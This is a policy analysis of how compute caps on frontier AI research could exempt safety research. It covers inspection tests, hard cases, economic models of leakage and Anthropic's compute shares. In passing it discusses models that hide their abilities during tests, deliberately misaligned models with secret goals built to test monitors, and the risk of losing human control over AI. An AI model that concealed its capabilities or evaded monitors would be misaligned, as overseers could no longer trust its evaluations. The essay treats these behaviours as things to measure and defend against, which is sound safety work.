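"Any positive effect" is very strict, and Larsen and Dean don't keep to it throughout. They exempt research with "minimal" effects on capability, and internal inference whose effects are not "significant". The choice of wording could determine whether a lot of compute counts towards the budget. Suppose an interpretability team spends 1 million GPU-hours and discovers by chance that one component of the model is redundant, which reduces the compute needed for the next training run by 0.1%. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, that saves about 70,000 GPU-hours. The whole million would count under the strict wording, but probably none of it would under the looser wording.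 A budget could instead count only the 70,000 GPU-hours the company gained, but someone would have to estimate that figure, and the company saves the same amount again on every later run.

Larsen and Dean admit that a precise definition is hard to give. They think the exact wording matters little as long as no company can use its exempt compute to greatly advance capability. This condition applies to the exempt category as a whole. Meeting it means keeping down the leakage share, the fraction of exempt compute that advances capability, and an auditor can't determine that share from any one job. In practice, Larsen and Dean expect AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs one at a time. Companies already make decisions of this kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute,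 and Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators verify them.

The two definitions give different results for some ordinary projects. Training the coding agent to admit unfinished tasks makes it more reliable and therefore more useful, so all of that training counts under Larsen and Dean's strict wording. Westover and Sheffield could leave it out if they accepted it as narrow safety work. Adapting a model to a hospital's forms has nothing to do with safety, but it also counts under the strict wording because it makes the model better at something. Westover and Sheffield would presumably leave it out as narrow product development.

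In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) suggested a more limited approach, in which policymakers would identify the automated AI research activities likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company passed a threshold, policymakers would encourage it to move resources elsewhere, for example into safety research. Most safety research would need no exemption, because the rule would not cover it. But IFP leaves open which activities to cover, and whether to choose them by their speed or by the kind of capability they develop. Policymakers would still have to decide how to classify many of the same borderline projects.

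### What an inspector could check

However the exemption is worded, an inspector has to classify actual computing jobs from evidence. The decision could depend on the researcher's purpose, the method, the effect on capability, whether the company publishes the results, or whether anyone later uses the trained model.

Purpose is the most natural test, since people usually define safety research by its aim, and the EU's exclusion for scientific research uses the same test. An inspector could judge purpose from project proposals, internal messages, interviews with the researchers and the team's past work, but nearly all of this evidence comes from the company. Once the rule is in force, everyone who writes a proposal will know how to describe an exempt project. Lifland and colleagues expect most research to mix safety and capability, and a researcher who sincerely has both aims will naturally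 emphasise the one that gets the compute. Larsen and Dean count misclassification among the attacks that worry them most, and note that it can happen without explicit deception.

Research sincerely meant to improve safety can still advance capabilities. If the flattery experiment showed that a certain mix of conversations improves coding, the company's capability teams could use the finding the next day.

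An inspector can check a research job's method without knowing the researchers' intentions. The logs that Larsen and Dean propose would contain each job's code and datasets, which would show whether the job changed a model's parameters. The simplest rule would count all training toward the budget and exempt everything that only runs a model. That rule would wrongly count the flattery experiment, because it involves training. It would also wrongly exempt generating a billion practice problems for the next model and the many problem attempts that reinforcement learning requires, because both are inference. A list of approved techniques, like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, could be more precise. But safety and capability researchers share most of their techniques, and the list would omit new ones.

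A project's effect on capability is the criterion closest to a budget's purpose. With a finished model, an inspector can compare test scores before and after the work. Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which is roughly how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their AI systems. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees several drawbacks to basing a limit on it. For classifying safety work, the main difficulty is that loss would not change if a safety project accidentally led to better reinforcement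 learning.

Most research jobs produce a finding rather than a finished model that can be tested, and the finding may have no effect until someone combines it with others a year later. By then the company has already used the compute and filed its report. Lifland and colleagues suggest that auditors could instead estimate how much a company would gain by building its safety teams' insights into its leading models, and then adjust the required amount of safety compute. Judging a whole research programme this way is more realistic than judging every job, but the auditors would need to understand the company's models nearly as well as its own engineers do.

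A publication rule makes such estimates less important. Lifland and colleagues argue that a company doing capability research on its published share of compute would fund the work alone but share the benefits with all its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so. An inspector would mainly check that the code and results are public. But if a company has to publish everything, its safety team may avoid using production code and algorithms, which would make its experiments less relevant to the models people use. Lifland and colleagues would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, with prior approval. Researchers could ask auditors for further redactions case by case. The requirement might start at 5% of compute, low enough to be tolerable even if all of it in effect went to capability research, and rise to perhaps 25% if the arrangement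 worked.

Publishing a result takes away a company's private advantage but doesn't necessarily slow AI progress. If a safety team publishes a better training method, every developer can adopt it, and the field may advance faster than if the company had kept it secret. A company far ahead of its rivals might also willingly publish a result that is useful only for models as large as its own.

A training job could also be exempt if nobody ever used the resulting model or built on it. Storage and access records would show whether the company had deleted the model, and the proposed logs would record whether a model's output fed into later training. The flattery experiment would qualify, but so would most capability experiments, because companies run them to learn which algorithm or dataset works best and then discard the models. The company keeps what it learned, as it does with the discarded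 branches that Casper and colleagues insist on counting. Deletion can be a useful extra condition for an exemption, but a budget that relied on it alone would leave out much of the research it was supposed to limit.

The tests work better together. If a company had to state a safety purpose, publish the results and delete the model, anyone passing off a capability experiment as safety research would have to give the findings away. The flattery experiment could easily meet these conditions. Some other safety work could not, because publishing it would help criminals or because the company intends to use the model it trains.

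### Seven hard cases

The tests give different results for much of what safety teams do. The results below assume that the method test counts all training, the effect test uses Larsen and Dean's strict wording, and the publication test exempts only work that a company could reasonably publish.

| Work | Purpose | Method | Effect | Publication | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | mixed | counts | counts | counts if the company keeps its methods secret | counts |
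| Interpretability | exempt | mostly exempt | depends on the findings | exempt | exempt |
| Training a deliberately misaligned model | exempt | counts | usually exempt | exempt | exempt if deleted |
| Misuse classifiers | exempt | training counts, running them does not | usually exempt | counts, since details help attackers | counts |
| AI agents doing alignment research | exempt | agents exempt, their training runs count | depends on the project | exempt | depends on what they build |
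| Fine-tuning to bring out full ability in a test | exempt | counts | disputed | partly exempt | exempt if deleted |
| Building test environments | exempt if for testing | mostly exempt | counts if useful for training | counts, since publication can spoil a test | exempt unless used in training |

In training from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the main model to give answers that score well. Researchers developed the technique partly to make AI systems do what people want, and it is also much of why chatbots are useful. It seems right to count this training toward a company's compute budget when the company applies it to its next product. But a safety researcher who wants to know why human feedback teaches models to flatter people has to run the same procedure on a smaller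 scale. A rule that counts or exempts the technique by name will misclassify one of these uses. The phrase "narrow safety activities" could separate them, if auditors can agree that the small study is narrow and the product training is not.

Interpretability research looks safe to exempt on almost every test because it mostly involves examining existing models, though some of its tools are small neural networks that need training. But its findings could also help capability research. A tool that shows which parts of a model detect deception may also show which parts do nothing, and a capability team can use that to build a cheaper model. A rule might exclude work that improves safety only by improving scores on standard tasks. That would catch some obvious cases of capability work relabelled as safety work, but it would still exempt every interpretability project, including any whose tools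 turned out to help capability teams more than safety teams.

Researchers train deliberately misaligned models, such as ones with a secret goal, to find out whether their tests and monitors would catch a model that became misaligned by accident. Developers rely on related work when they argue that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites the company's experience with "adversarially-designed training processes" as evidence that its models are unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The method test counts all of this work toward the budget, while the other tests mostly exempt it. The exemption becomes harder to justify as the experiments get bigger. A small model with a secret goal may reveal little about a large one, so the team will want to copy the company's real training process as closely as possible. An exempt run that copies the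 whole process also lets the company test its own recipe without using its compute budget.

Misuse classifiers are models that check conversations for dangerous requests. Companies train them to use them, so they fail the test of later use, and publishing their details would help people evade them. Yet they have one of the best claims to an exemption, since blocking requests for weapons does not make the main model more capable. Larsen and Dean solve this by giving "safeguard classifiers" their own category, with 4% of the example company's compute. The category works as long as the classifiers check customers' conversations. If the company runs the same classifier over its training data, the work becomes data filtering, which Larsen and Dean list as a central capability activity. Casper and colleagues would exempt this filtering if it removed only harmful material and did not improve the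 model.

AI agents doing alignment research may become the largest of the seven cases. IFP reports an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety and achieved a 97% performance improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time, five to seven days. Results like these give a company good reason to run thousands of such agents, so a safety team that used to need a few chips could use up a large exemption. Even if the company's purpose is sincere, agents that can propose and test hypotheses about alignment can do the same for training methods, so improving them for safety research also improves them for capability research. An auditor might reasonably exempt the hours that agents spend on alignment problems but count any work that improves the agents themselves toward the compute budget.

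Instead of capping compute, a "deployment lag" would let a company do AI research only with models that are at least a certain number of months old. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate the two approaches about equal, with compute caps perhaps slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A lag still leaves a problem of definition, because someone has to decide whether safety teams may use newer models. Ideally, elifland and romeo would let companies use newer models for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop these exceptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

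Evaluators sometimes fine-tune a copy of a model before testing it, because a model may score badly if it lacks practice or is hiding what it can do. Lifland and colleagues recommend this as a check on companies that train their models to underperform. To find out whether a model can automate AI research, an auditor would fine-tune it on AI research tasks. The regulator's test therefore produces a copy that is better at AI research, which the budget is meant to slow down. Requiring the copy to be deleted works well as a condition of the exemption, since the evaluators need only the score, and a company that keeps the copy for its own researchers has gone beyond testing. Requiring publication works less well, because although the score can be public, a full account of how to bring out a dangerous ability probably should not be.

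Test environments are the clearest case of one product serving both safety and capability research. The simulated break-ins described earlier require computer systems, tasks and a grader that recognises success, and reinforcement learning requires the same things. A company could build 500 environments in March, genuinely intending them for testing, and train on them in June. Building them would have involved little or no training, and publishing them in March might have spoiled the test, because other models could then have trained on them. Only the later use distinguishes the two kinds of research. An auditor could exempt the work provisionally and count it against the compute budget if the environments are ever used in training. That would require keeping the accounts open for years, but an inspector can check later use in records, which isn't possible for most judgements about purpose.

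The purpose test exempts nearly all of the seven cases, so it does little to constrain a company. The method test is much easier to apply, but it counts deliberately misaligned models and fine-tuning for tests toward the budget, and both have good claims to an exemption. The later-use test gives sensible results for those two but would force companies to count their misuse classifiers. A workable exemption would probably need different conditions for different kinds of work, such as exempting misaligned models only if the company deletes them and putting classifiers in a separate category. Westover and Sheffield require a definition that experts can agree on how to apply, and each added condition makes that harder.

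### The case for counting everything

Given these difficulties, a legislator might prefer no exemption. That would satisfy Westover and Sheffield's three criteria and be much simpler than their own definition. Companies would gain nothing by relabelling projects, because every project would count toward the budget. Auditors would still have to find the chips and add up the hours, but they would not have to judge whether interpretability work qualifies as safety research.

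Most practical versions of the budget would still exempt service to customers. In the most extreme version, which Lifland and colleagues describe as essentially a pause, companies must use all their compute for external inference and leave idle whatever they can't sell. Even this rule has to separate ordinary customer use from inference that produces training data for the company, because an outside firm could use the company's models to generate the data and pass it back. Lifland and colleagues would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from their customers. Auditors would probably find this boundary much easier to police than the one between safety and capability research.

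Leakage also matters more as the cap gets tighter. Lifland and colleagues suggest shares that leave 5% of compute for capability research, and they assume, without measuring it, that the published safety work advances capabilities as much as another 5% would. If they are right, the safety work doubles the effective allowance. At a company that already spends 64% of its compute on capability research, an extra 5 percentage points would hardly matter.

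Supporters of a simple rule can add that slower progress helps safety researchers by giving them more time with each generation of models. Small experiments would fit under almost any cap. A simple rule is also quicker to write. Leicht warns that if politicians demand a way to pace AI before anyone has worked out a clever one, they will choose a blunt one, such as moving all compute to external inference. A budget that counts all research would be milder than that.

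The worry about unlimited leakage applies only to exemptions without a cap. Under a single cap of 19% on all research, a company can legally spend the whole 19% on capability research. Under a 15% cap on capability research plus a safety exemption capped at 4%, it can reach 19% only by labeling as much capability research as possible as safety. A capped exemption therefore never allows more capability research than a single cap of the same total size, and it allows less if companies are even partly honest. The single cap is still cheaper to audit, and it doesn't put honest companies at a disadvantage.

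The main objection to counting all research toward the cap is that it would leave too little compute for safety work. In Larsen and Dean's example, exempt research grows from 4% to 11% of the company's compute when the company shifts away from capability research. If that 11% had to fit under a 15% cap, only 4% would remain for capability research, and a company with strong competitors would be unlikely to choose that split. The company could use the chips freed by the cap only to serve customers, or leave them idle.

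Slowing down is only one way to make AI development safer. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes capability restraint from safety progress (the ability to develop new levels of capability safely) and risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast the dangers). A budget provides restraint, but if safety experiments and tests count against it, it discourages the other two. The effect on evaluation could be especially harmful, because regulators need test results to judge whether the cap is tight enough, and each additional test would leave the company less compute for research. Lifland and colleagues would like to reserve a share of compute for safety even in a full pause, although they acknowledge that this would make the pause more complicated to enforce.

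A legislature could count all compute toward the cap and also set a minimum share for safety research. A company with a 15% cap might have to use at least a third of that allowance for safety research. But the company would then have to show which of its work met the requirement, and it would again have a reason to describe capability research as safety research.

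## What economic models predict about an exemption

Suppose a company may spend 15% of its compute on capability research, and safety research is exempt. The cap applies only to what the company reports as capability research, but AI progress also depends on any exempt compute that advances capability. If B is the budget, E the exempt compute and s the leakage share (the fraction of E that advances capability), the total compute advancing capability is B + sE. If E is 10% of the company's compute and s is one half, the effective cap is 15 + 0.5 × 10, or 20%.

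A leakage share of one half can arise in different ways. Half of the exempt compute might go to relabelled capability research and the rest to pure safety work. Or every project might be honestly labelled, with each hour helping capability half as much as an hour of ordinary capability research. The effective cap is 20% in both cases, but an auditor looking for false labels would find them only in the first.

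The leakage share also probably rises as the exemption grows. Suppose a company exempts 10% of its compute but has real safety projects for only 4%, and a tenth of that 4% leaks. Managers fill the other 6% with whatever they can describe as safety research, and nine-tenths of that leaks. Leakage across the whole exemption is then 58%, so an estimate based on the original projects would be far too low.

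Hidden compute is worse, because all of it adds to capability. Lifland thinks work on unmonitored compute could get around nearly any limit on research inputs. Larsen and Dean think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

A legislator who expected companies to use half of a 10% exemption for relabelled non-exempt work could keep the effective cap at 15% by setting the nominal budget at 10% instead of 15%. But a company that used the exemption only for exempt research would then get 10% for its other work, a third less than the legislator intended, while a company that filled the whole exemption with relabelled work would get 20%.

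### From extra compute to faster progress

Increasing research compute by a third speeds up software progress (better algorithms and methods) by less than a third, because research also needs people, or AI agents, to come up with ideas and write the code that tests them. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) represents this with a function credited to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. If labour stays fixed, raising research compute from 15% to 20% multiplies progress by (20/15)^0.45, or about 1.14, which makes it about 14% faster than the cap was meant to allow.

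The same calculation for other values, always with a 15% budget, gives these speed-ups:

| Exempt compute | 10% leaks | 25% leaks | 50% leaks | 100% leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of all compute | 1% | 3% | 6% | 11% |
| 10% of all compute | 3% | 7% | 14% | 26% |
| 25% of all compute | 7% | 17% | 31% | 55% |

An exemption for 4% of compute barely matters unless most of it leaks. At 25%, even a modest leakage share is noticeable.

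Cutting capability research from the 64% in Larsen and Dean's example to 15% reduces the pace of progress to 52% of its original level, or to 59% with 5 points of leakage. Most of the slowdown therefore remains in the central example, but a company has a stronger motive to cheat once the cap binds. Under the same function, an extra GPU-hour adds about 2.2 times as much progress at a research share of 15% as at 64%, and about four times as much at 5%.

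Holding labour fixed is the most doubtful step. In Tadepalli's version, labour includes AI labour, which runs on chips. If a company used its leaked compute to run more research agents as well as more experiments, both inputs could rise by a third. Because the exponents add to one, progress would also rise by a third, instead of by 14%.

Better agents could also offset the cap's effect by speeding up labour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold labour acceleration as the point where Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI systems and having no AI but staff who do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post considers it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that point with Mythos, one of its models. If a company did reach it, the function would give 2.1 times as much progress with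 the same research compute. Increasing labour about 3.3 times would be enough to cancel the whole slowdown caused by the drop from 64% to 15%.

The share of the recent speed-up that comes from compute is disputed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusual access to the company, estimates that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research, according to Tadepalli. Tadepalli argues that a company buys more research compute when its researchers become more productive, and that counting the effect of this extra compute separately brings AI's share below 50%. If so, limits on research compute are more effective than they look, and loopholes in them do more harm. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

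Greenblatt's function also makes a fairly generous assumption about substitution: a company can always make up for scarce compute with enough extra labour. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses the possibility that progress stalls for lack of compute however much AI labour is available, and calls it the best objection to a runaway improvement in software. In that case, leakage through an exemption would matter more, especially under a tight cap. Suppose the function has the same weights at the starting point but an elasticity of substitution of one half, which makes labour a poor replacement for compute. Cutting research compute from 64% to 15% then reduces the pace to 40% of its original level, compared with 52% under Greenblatt's function, and 5 points of leakage speed it up again by 24% instead of 14%.

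### Who gives up the compute for safety

So far leakage has counted only as a loss, but the exempt work also reduces risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models both effects in a single company that starts with 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on customers. Total compute doubles every six months. The model covers a "takeoff period" from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts, which lasts 18 months at full speed.

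The pace of progress depends on how good the current model is at research and on the square root of research compute (an exponent of 0.5, close to Greenblatt's 0.45). Halving the research share cuts the pace at any given moment to 71% of what it would otherwise be, but it delays the end of the takeoff period by only 4.1 months, because the slower company reaches the later stages with more chips. If compute didn't grow, the delay would be 7.5 months.

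The model estimates the risk of permanently losing human control over AI. Part of this risk builds up with each month spent at a dangerous level of capability, and part comes with each gain in capability, regardless of how fast the company makes it. Gan writes the monthly hazard as (h + k × pace) × e^(−S), where h and k are the sizes of those two parts and S is the stock of safety knowledge, which scales down all later risk. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Half of the learning happens without dedicated compute, such as by studying deployed models. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share of compute, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% raises total learning by only about a fifth.

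A regulator then chooses the split that minimises the probability of catastrophe under two constraints. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and no capability milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake.

Extra safety compute can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers keeps progress on schedule. Taking it from research gives safety knowledge longer to accumulate before each stage, but the company also spends longer at each stage, and customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that will be freed when capability research is finished. At a steady split of 50% research, 14.8% safety and 35.2% customers, moving one more percentage point from research to safety delays completion by 0.11 months and reduces hazard by 25%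 more than moving it from customers would.

Whether the larger cut is worth the delay depends on how much compute customers can use after the takeoff period. If they can take over everything research no longer needs, their share jumps to 95% and each month of delay causes a large loss, so it is better to take safety compute from customers. If they can't use more than their original 45%, delay causes little loss and it is better to take the compute from research. The better source changes at a customer share of 63.5%, which Gan calls the funding threshold.

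With research left at 50% and the safety share constant, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Using the safety compute early lowers it to 51%, with more than a third of all compute going to safety at the start and the share falling back to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Knowledge gained early protects against nearly all of the later risk, and customers lose less when compute is diverted early because the models are still weaker. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. Letting the regulator cut research as well lowers the 51% by less than one percentage point.

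These results are more useful for deciding how to divide compute than for estimating how dangerous AI is. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by Lifland and colleagues, and Gan fits the productivity of safety research to their judgement that a more careful regime would bring the risk down to 40%. That judgement largely determines how much safety compute helps. In a variant where safety research is a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers are the same, the risk starts at 98%, and a constant safety share of 14.5% reduces it by only about one percentage point. In another variant, the danger continues at full strength after the takeoff period, and the same safety share leaves the risk at 99%.

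Whether safety compute should come from capability research also depends on how much compute that research uses at the outset. If its share is above 64%, taking compute from it causes so few months of delay that the safety compute should come from there, however much compute customers can use. Gan infers from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and concludes that on those figures the safety compute should come from research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%.

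If safety research counts toward a binding cap, any more of it comes out of capability research, whereas an exemption lets the company take the compute from customers or idle chips. Gan's analysis of Anthropic would therefore support counting safety research at present. But once a 15% cap is in force, the same formula gives a delay of about 0.44 months for each further percentage point taken from research, four times as much as at 50%. Because Gan's model counts delay as a disadvantage, this supports the exemption, though someone who wants as much delay as possible would take it as a reason to count everything.

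### When safety work also speeds up capability

Gan assumes that the regulator can observe each use of compute and enforce the split, and that the company has no aims of its own, so relabelling is impossible in the model. Gan does allow for honest spillover, using a method equivalent to the leakage formula. In some variants, each unit of safety compute adds as much to capability as 0.2 units of capability research.

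Leakage has a small direct effect at an uncapped company because safety research is small compared with capability research. If 20% of safety compute also advances capability, and safety research grows from 5% to 14.5% of compute while capability research stays at 50%, the compute that advances capability rises from 51% to 52.9%. The pace increases by less than 2%, and the probability of catastrophe is 58.7% instead of 58.1%. The effect would be larger at a tightly capped company, where the same leakage from a 10% exemption would add 2 percentage points to a 15% budget, or 13% more compute.

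If safety work also advances capability, an effect called spillover, moving compute from research to safety causes less delay and less loss of service to customers. A regulator who knew this could set aside much more compute for safety within the same limits on lost services. Gan compares rules that a regulator must fix in advance with what an informed regulator would choose, across 13 assumptions about how safety research works. Without spillover, committing in advance raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points under the baseline service limit. With spillover, it raises the probability by up to 5.9 points if customers can use all the freed compute. Learning whether spillover exists would remove that increase, while learning whether safety research is unproductive would not change it.

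A regulator with a limited budget for measurement might therefore do better to study leakage than how well safety research works. The comparison assumes that the answer is free and certain, and it covers only rules with constant shares. It also leaves out companies' incentive to understate their leakage shares, which they know better than anyone else does.

### Four designs with the same numbers

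A legislator has at least four ways to treat safety research. Each of the versions below is meant to leave room for capability research at 15% of compute and safety research at 10%:

- A full exemption caps capability research at 15% and doesn't limit safety research at all.
- A capped exemption does the same but exempts at most 10%.
- A minimum share requires at least 10% for safety and at least 75% for customers, which leaves 15% for everything else.
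- A larger budget without an exemption allows 25% for all research together.

The table compares three companies that would each otherwise spend 64% of their compute on capability research. The first spends 10% on safety research, half of which leaks into capability. The second does no safety research and reports honestly. The third also does none, but labels as much capability research as it can as safety. For each company, the table gives the effective share, meaning the share of compute that in effect advances capability, with the delay in brackets. The delays use Gan's formula for progress, with 64% as the starting share and a takeoff period of 18 months at full speed. The period then ends in month 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/√r), where r is the effective share divided by 64%.

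| Design | 10% safety research, half leaks | No safety research, honest reports | No safety research, maximum relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | 20% (7.1 months) | 15% (9.1 months) | 64% (no delay) |
| Capped exemption | 20% (7.1 months) | 15% (9.1 months) | 25% (5.7 months) |
| Minimum share | 20% (7.1 months) | not allowed | 25% (5.7 months) |
| Larger budget, no exemption | 20% (7.1 months) | 25% (5.7 months) | 25% (5.7 months) |

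The company with real safety projects gets the same result under every design, so the choice depends on how companies behave when they have little interest in safety research or are willing to cheat. Only a full exemption lets companies undo the cap entirely by relabelling. Under the larger budget, companies have nothing to relabel, but even an honest company can reach 25%.

A capped exemption looks best on these numbers, though its 10% limit could restrict useful work. Gan's best schedule starts with more than a third of compute in safety research. That would need a large exemption in the first months and a smaller one later, perhaps with unused hours expiring so that a company couldn't save them for a time when relabelling is more profitable. Most proposals instead raise the safety share as models improve. That would be better if safety research became much more productive with better models,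 for example because the models did the research. In Gan's calibration, late spending could be better only if that productivity rose more than 3.16-fold over the takeoff period, and nobody has measured it well enough to know whether it would.

A minimum share may lead companies to label more capability research as safety work than an exemption of the same size would, because a company can leave an exemption unused. Under a 10% minimum, a company with good safety projects for only 3% of its compute would have to find something to fill the other 7%, and capability research with a thin connection to safety is the obvious candidate.

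A minimum share for safety research without any cap can speed up AI progress. Suppose the company has to raise safety research by 10 points of its compute, and half of that increase leaks, meaning it also advances capabilities. This adds 5 points of capability compute. If the company takes fewer than 5 of the 10 points from capability research and the rest from customers, the total compute that advances capabilities rises. More generally, a minimum share speeds up progress whenever the fraction of new safety compute taken from capability research is smaller than the fraction that leaks. Combining the minimum with a cap or a required customer share prevents this.

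### The proposals of August and November 2026

The August plan from the AI Futures Project, Lifland and colleagues' forecasting group, combines minimum shares in this way, with 70% for customers and 25% for safety. Their guess that leakage would double the remaining 5% corresponds to a leakage share of only 20%. That leakage would make software progress 37% faster by Greenblatt's function and shorten the delay from 17 months to 12 by the table's formula. The plan is therefore more sensitive to leakage than a 15% cap with a modest exemption, though it would still delay progress longer.

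The plan has a safeguard that doesn't depend on knowing the leakage share. The government would measure the capabilities of companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the minimum shares accordingly. If exempt work advanced capability more than expected, the measurements should eventually detect it, whoever was responsible. However, the correction would come after the capability already existed, and it would apply to every company unless the rules allowed different shares for different developers.

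Lifland and colleagues would eventually prefer to limit risk itself, for example to less than 1% existential risk per month, with outside assessors judging each company. A company could then choose how much safety research to do. Gan's results suggest how demanding such a limit would be. A total risk of 51% over 18 months means an average hazard of about 4% a month, four times the limit. In the lower case, the total risk is 14% and the average hazard is about 0.8% a month. That is below the limit, but the hazard isn't spread evenly, so some months could still exceed it.

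Gan's formula gives a delay of 9 months for the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean proposed in November; they estimated about a year. The agreement is only weak support, since Gan borrowed the 18-month scenario from the same group. Both figures are still plausible, because if a company's compute doubles every six months, 15% of it will provide as much research compute in 12 to 13 months as 64% does today. A cap set as a share of growing compute therefore only delays the research.

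In the central example, leakage reduces the delay from 9.1 to 7.1 months, or by about a fifth. The same reduction would take two or three months from Larsen and Dean's year. They think even the full year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up a more lasting regime. Lifland wrote in December that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If that is right, losing a few months matters mainly if governments would have reached an agreement in that time.

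Customers get more compute under Larsen and Dean's plan. In their example of a company after reallocation, capability work gets 20% of compute in total, and customers' share rises from 19% to 51%. Safety research and misuse classifiers gain only 7 percentage points each. Safety could get a larger share and customers would still have more compute than before, so it is hard to argue that the company can't spare the compute for safety.

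IFP sets no fixed share. Under its threshold plan, companies could also move resources, including talent as well as compute, to society's resilience or to the wider use of existing AI. In Greenblatt's function, moving a fifth of a company's research compute elsewhere slows software progress by about 10%, but moving a fifth of its researchers as well slows it by 20%. Moving researchers also makes relabelling harder to hide, because a capability project filed under safety needs capability researchers to run it.

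IFP wants near-term policies to minimise any slowdown in the use of existing AI and to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies. A generous exemption without good checks would probably disadvantage them, since a careful company would file its borderline projects as capability research while its competitors filed theirs as safety. IFP also accepts that paced AI research might still improve capabilities much faster than it does today, so some leakage would matter less for its aims than for the AI Futures Project's.

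*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, by the pseudonymous ptd (2026), makes a more modest proposal. Companies would commit to devoting 25% of their compute to safety by the time their models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and more after that. The ECI combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% is the midpoint of the 20 to 30% of capital costs that nuclear plants often spend on safety.

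The choice of 205 is based on a rough comparison of disasters. Chernobyl caused about $700 billion in damage, and the post estimates that the worst AI attack so far caused $3 billion to $6 billion. It also assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index. Seven doublings would multiply the damage by 128, roughly the ratio between the two disasters, and add 35 points to GPT-6 Astra's score, which gives 205. ptd calls the assumption about danger heavily simplified and inaccurate. ptd also thinks 25% is obviously not enough so close to AI that outperforms top experts, which the AI Futures Project's forecasting model places at 210. The argument for the commitment is that companies might accept it and that it would set a precedent for stricter rules.

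ptd's commitment sets a minimum share for safety research but doesn't cap capability research, so it is open to the problem described above. Larsen and Dean's example company would have to raise its safety research from 4% to 25% of compute. If half of all safety research leaked and the extra 21 points came entirely from capability research, software progress would slow by about 7%. If only 5 points came from capability research and the other 16 came from customers and idle chips, progress would be nearly 4% faster than before. The commitment would be sure to slow progress only if it had a rule about where the compute comes from, or if the share of safety research that leaked were well below one half.

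## How much compute safety teams, evaluators and universities use

Larsen and Dean invented the 4% that their example company devotes to safety research. The closest thing to a measured figure comes from Anthropic, which added up its own compute for one week in July 2026. Evaluators publish the cost of single tests but rarely the cost of a whole programme. Universities' compute use is the easiest to estimate, because they announce the size of their machines and of many of their training runs.

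### One week at Anthropic

Safety research took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic called the estimate conservative. The figure excludes work that helps both safety and capability, as well as a separate pool of compute that runs safety classifiers.

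Larsen and Dean count mixed work as capability research and put classifiers in their own category, which is nearly how a strict exemption would treat them. The 6% is therefore a fair guide to what such an exemption would have covered that week. A looser exemption that included mixed work could cover much more. If a tenth of the other 94% was mixed work, such as training a coding agent to admit that it hasn't finished a task, the total would rise to about 15% of research compute.

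Two news reports agree on the 6% figure but disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the research that AI systems themselves carry out, which would make it about twice safety's share of Anthropic's research compute overall. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead gives 12% as the share of research compute that goes to all AI-driven research, whether or not it concerns safety.

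Setting a company-wide budget requires knowing safety research's share of all compute, which depends on how much of the total goes to research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. If Anthropic did the same in July, safety research used 3% of its total compute. If research used 73%, the share of Anthropic's compute spending that Gan attributes to everything except paying customers, safety research used 4.4%. Larsen and Dean's figure of 4% falls within this range, but they published it two months after Anthropic's disclosure and may have based it on that disclosure, so it doesn't independently confirm the range.

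These are small shares of a very large total. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If spending is proportional to chip use, between $300 million and $440 million of that went to safety research. By comparison, the company's entire compute bill for 2023 was $433 million.

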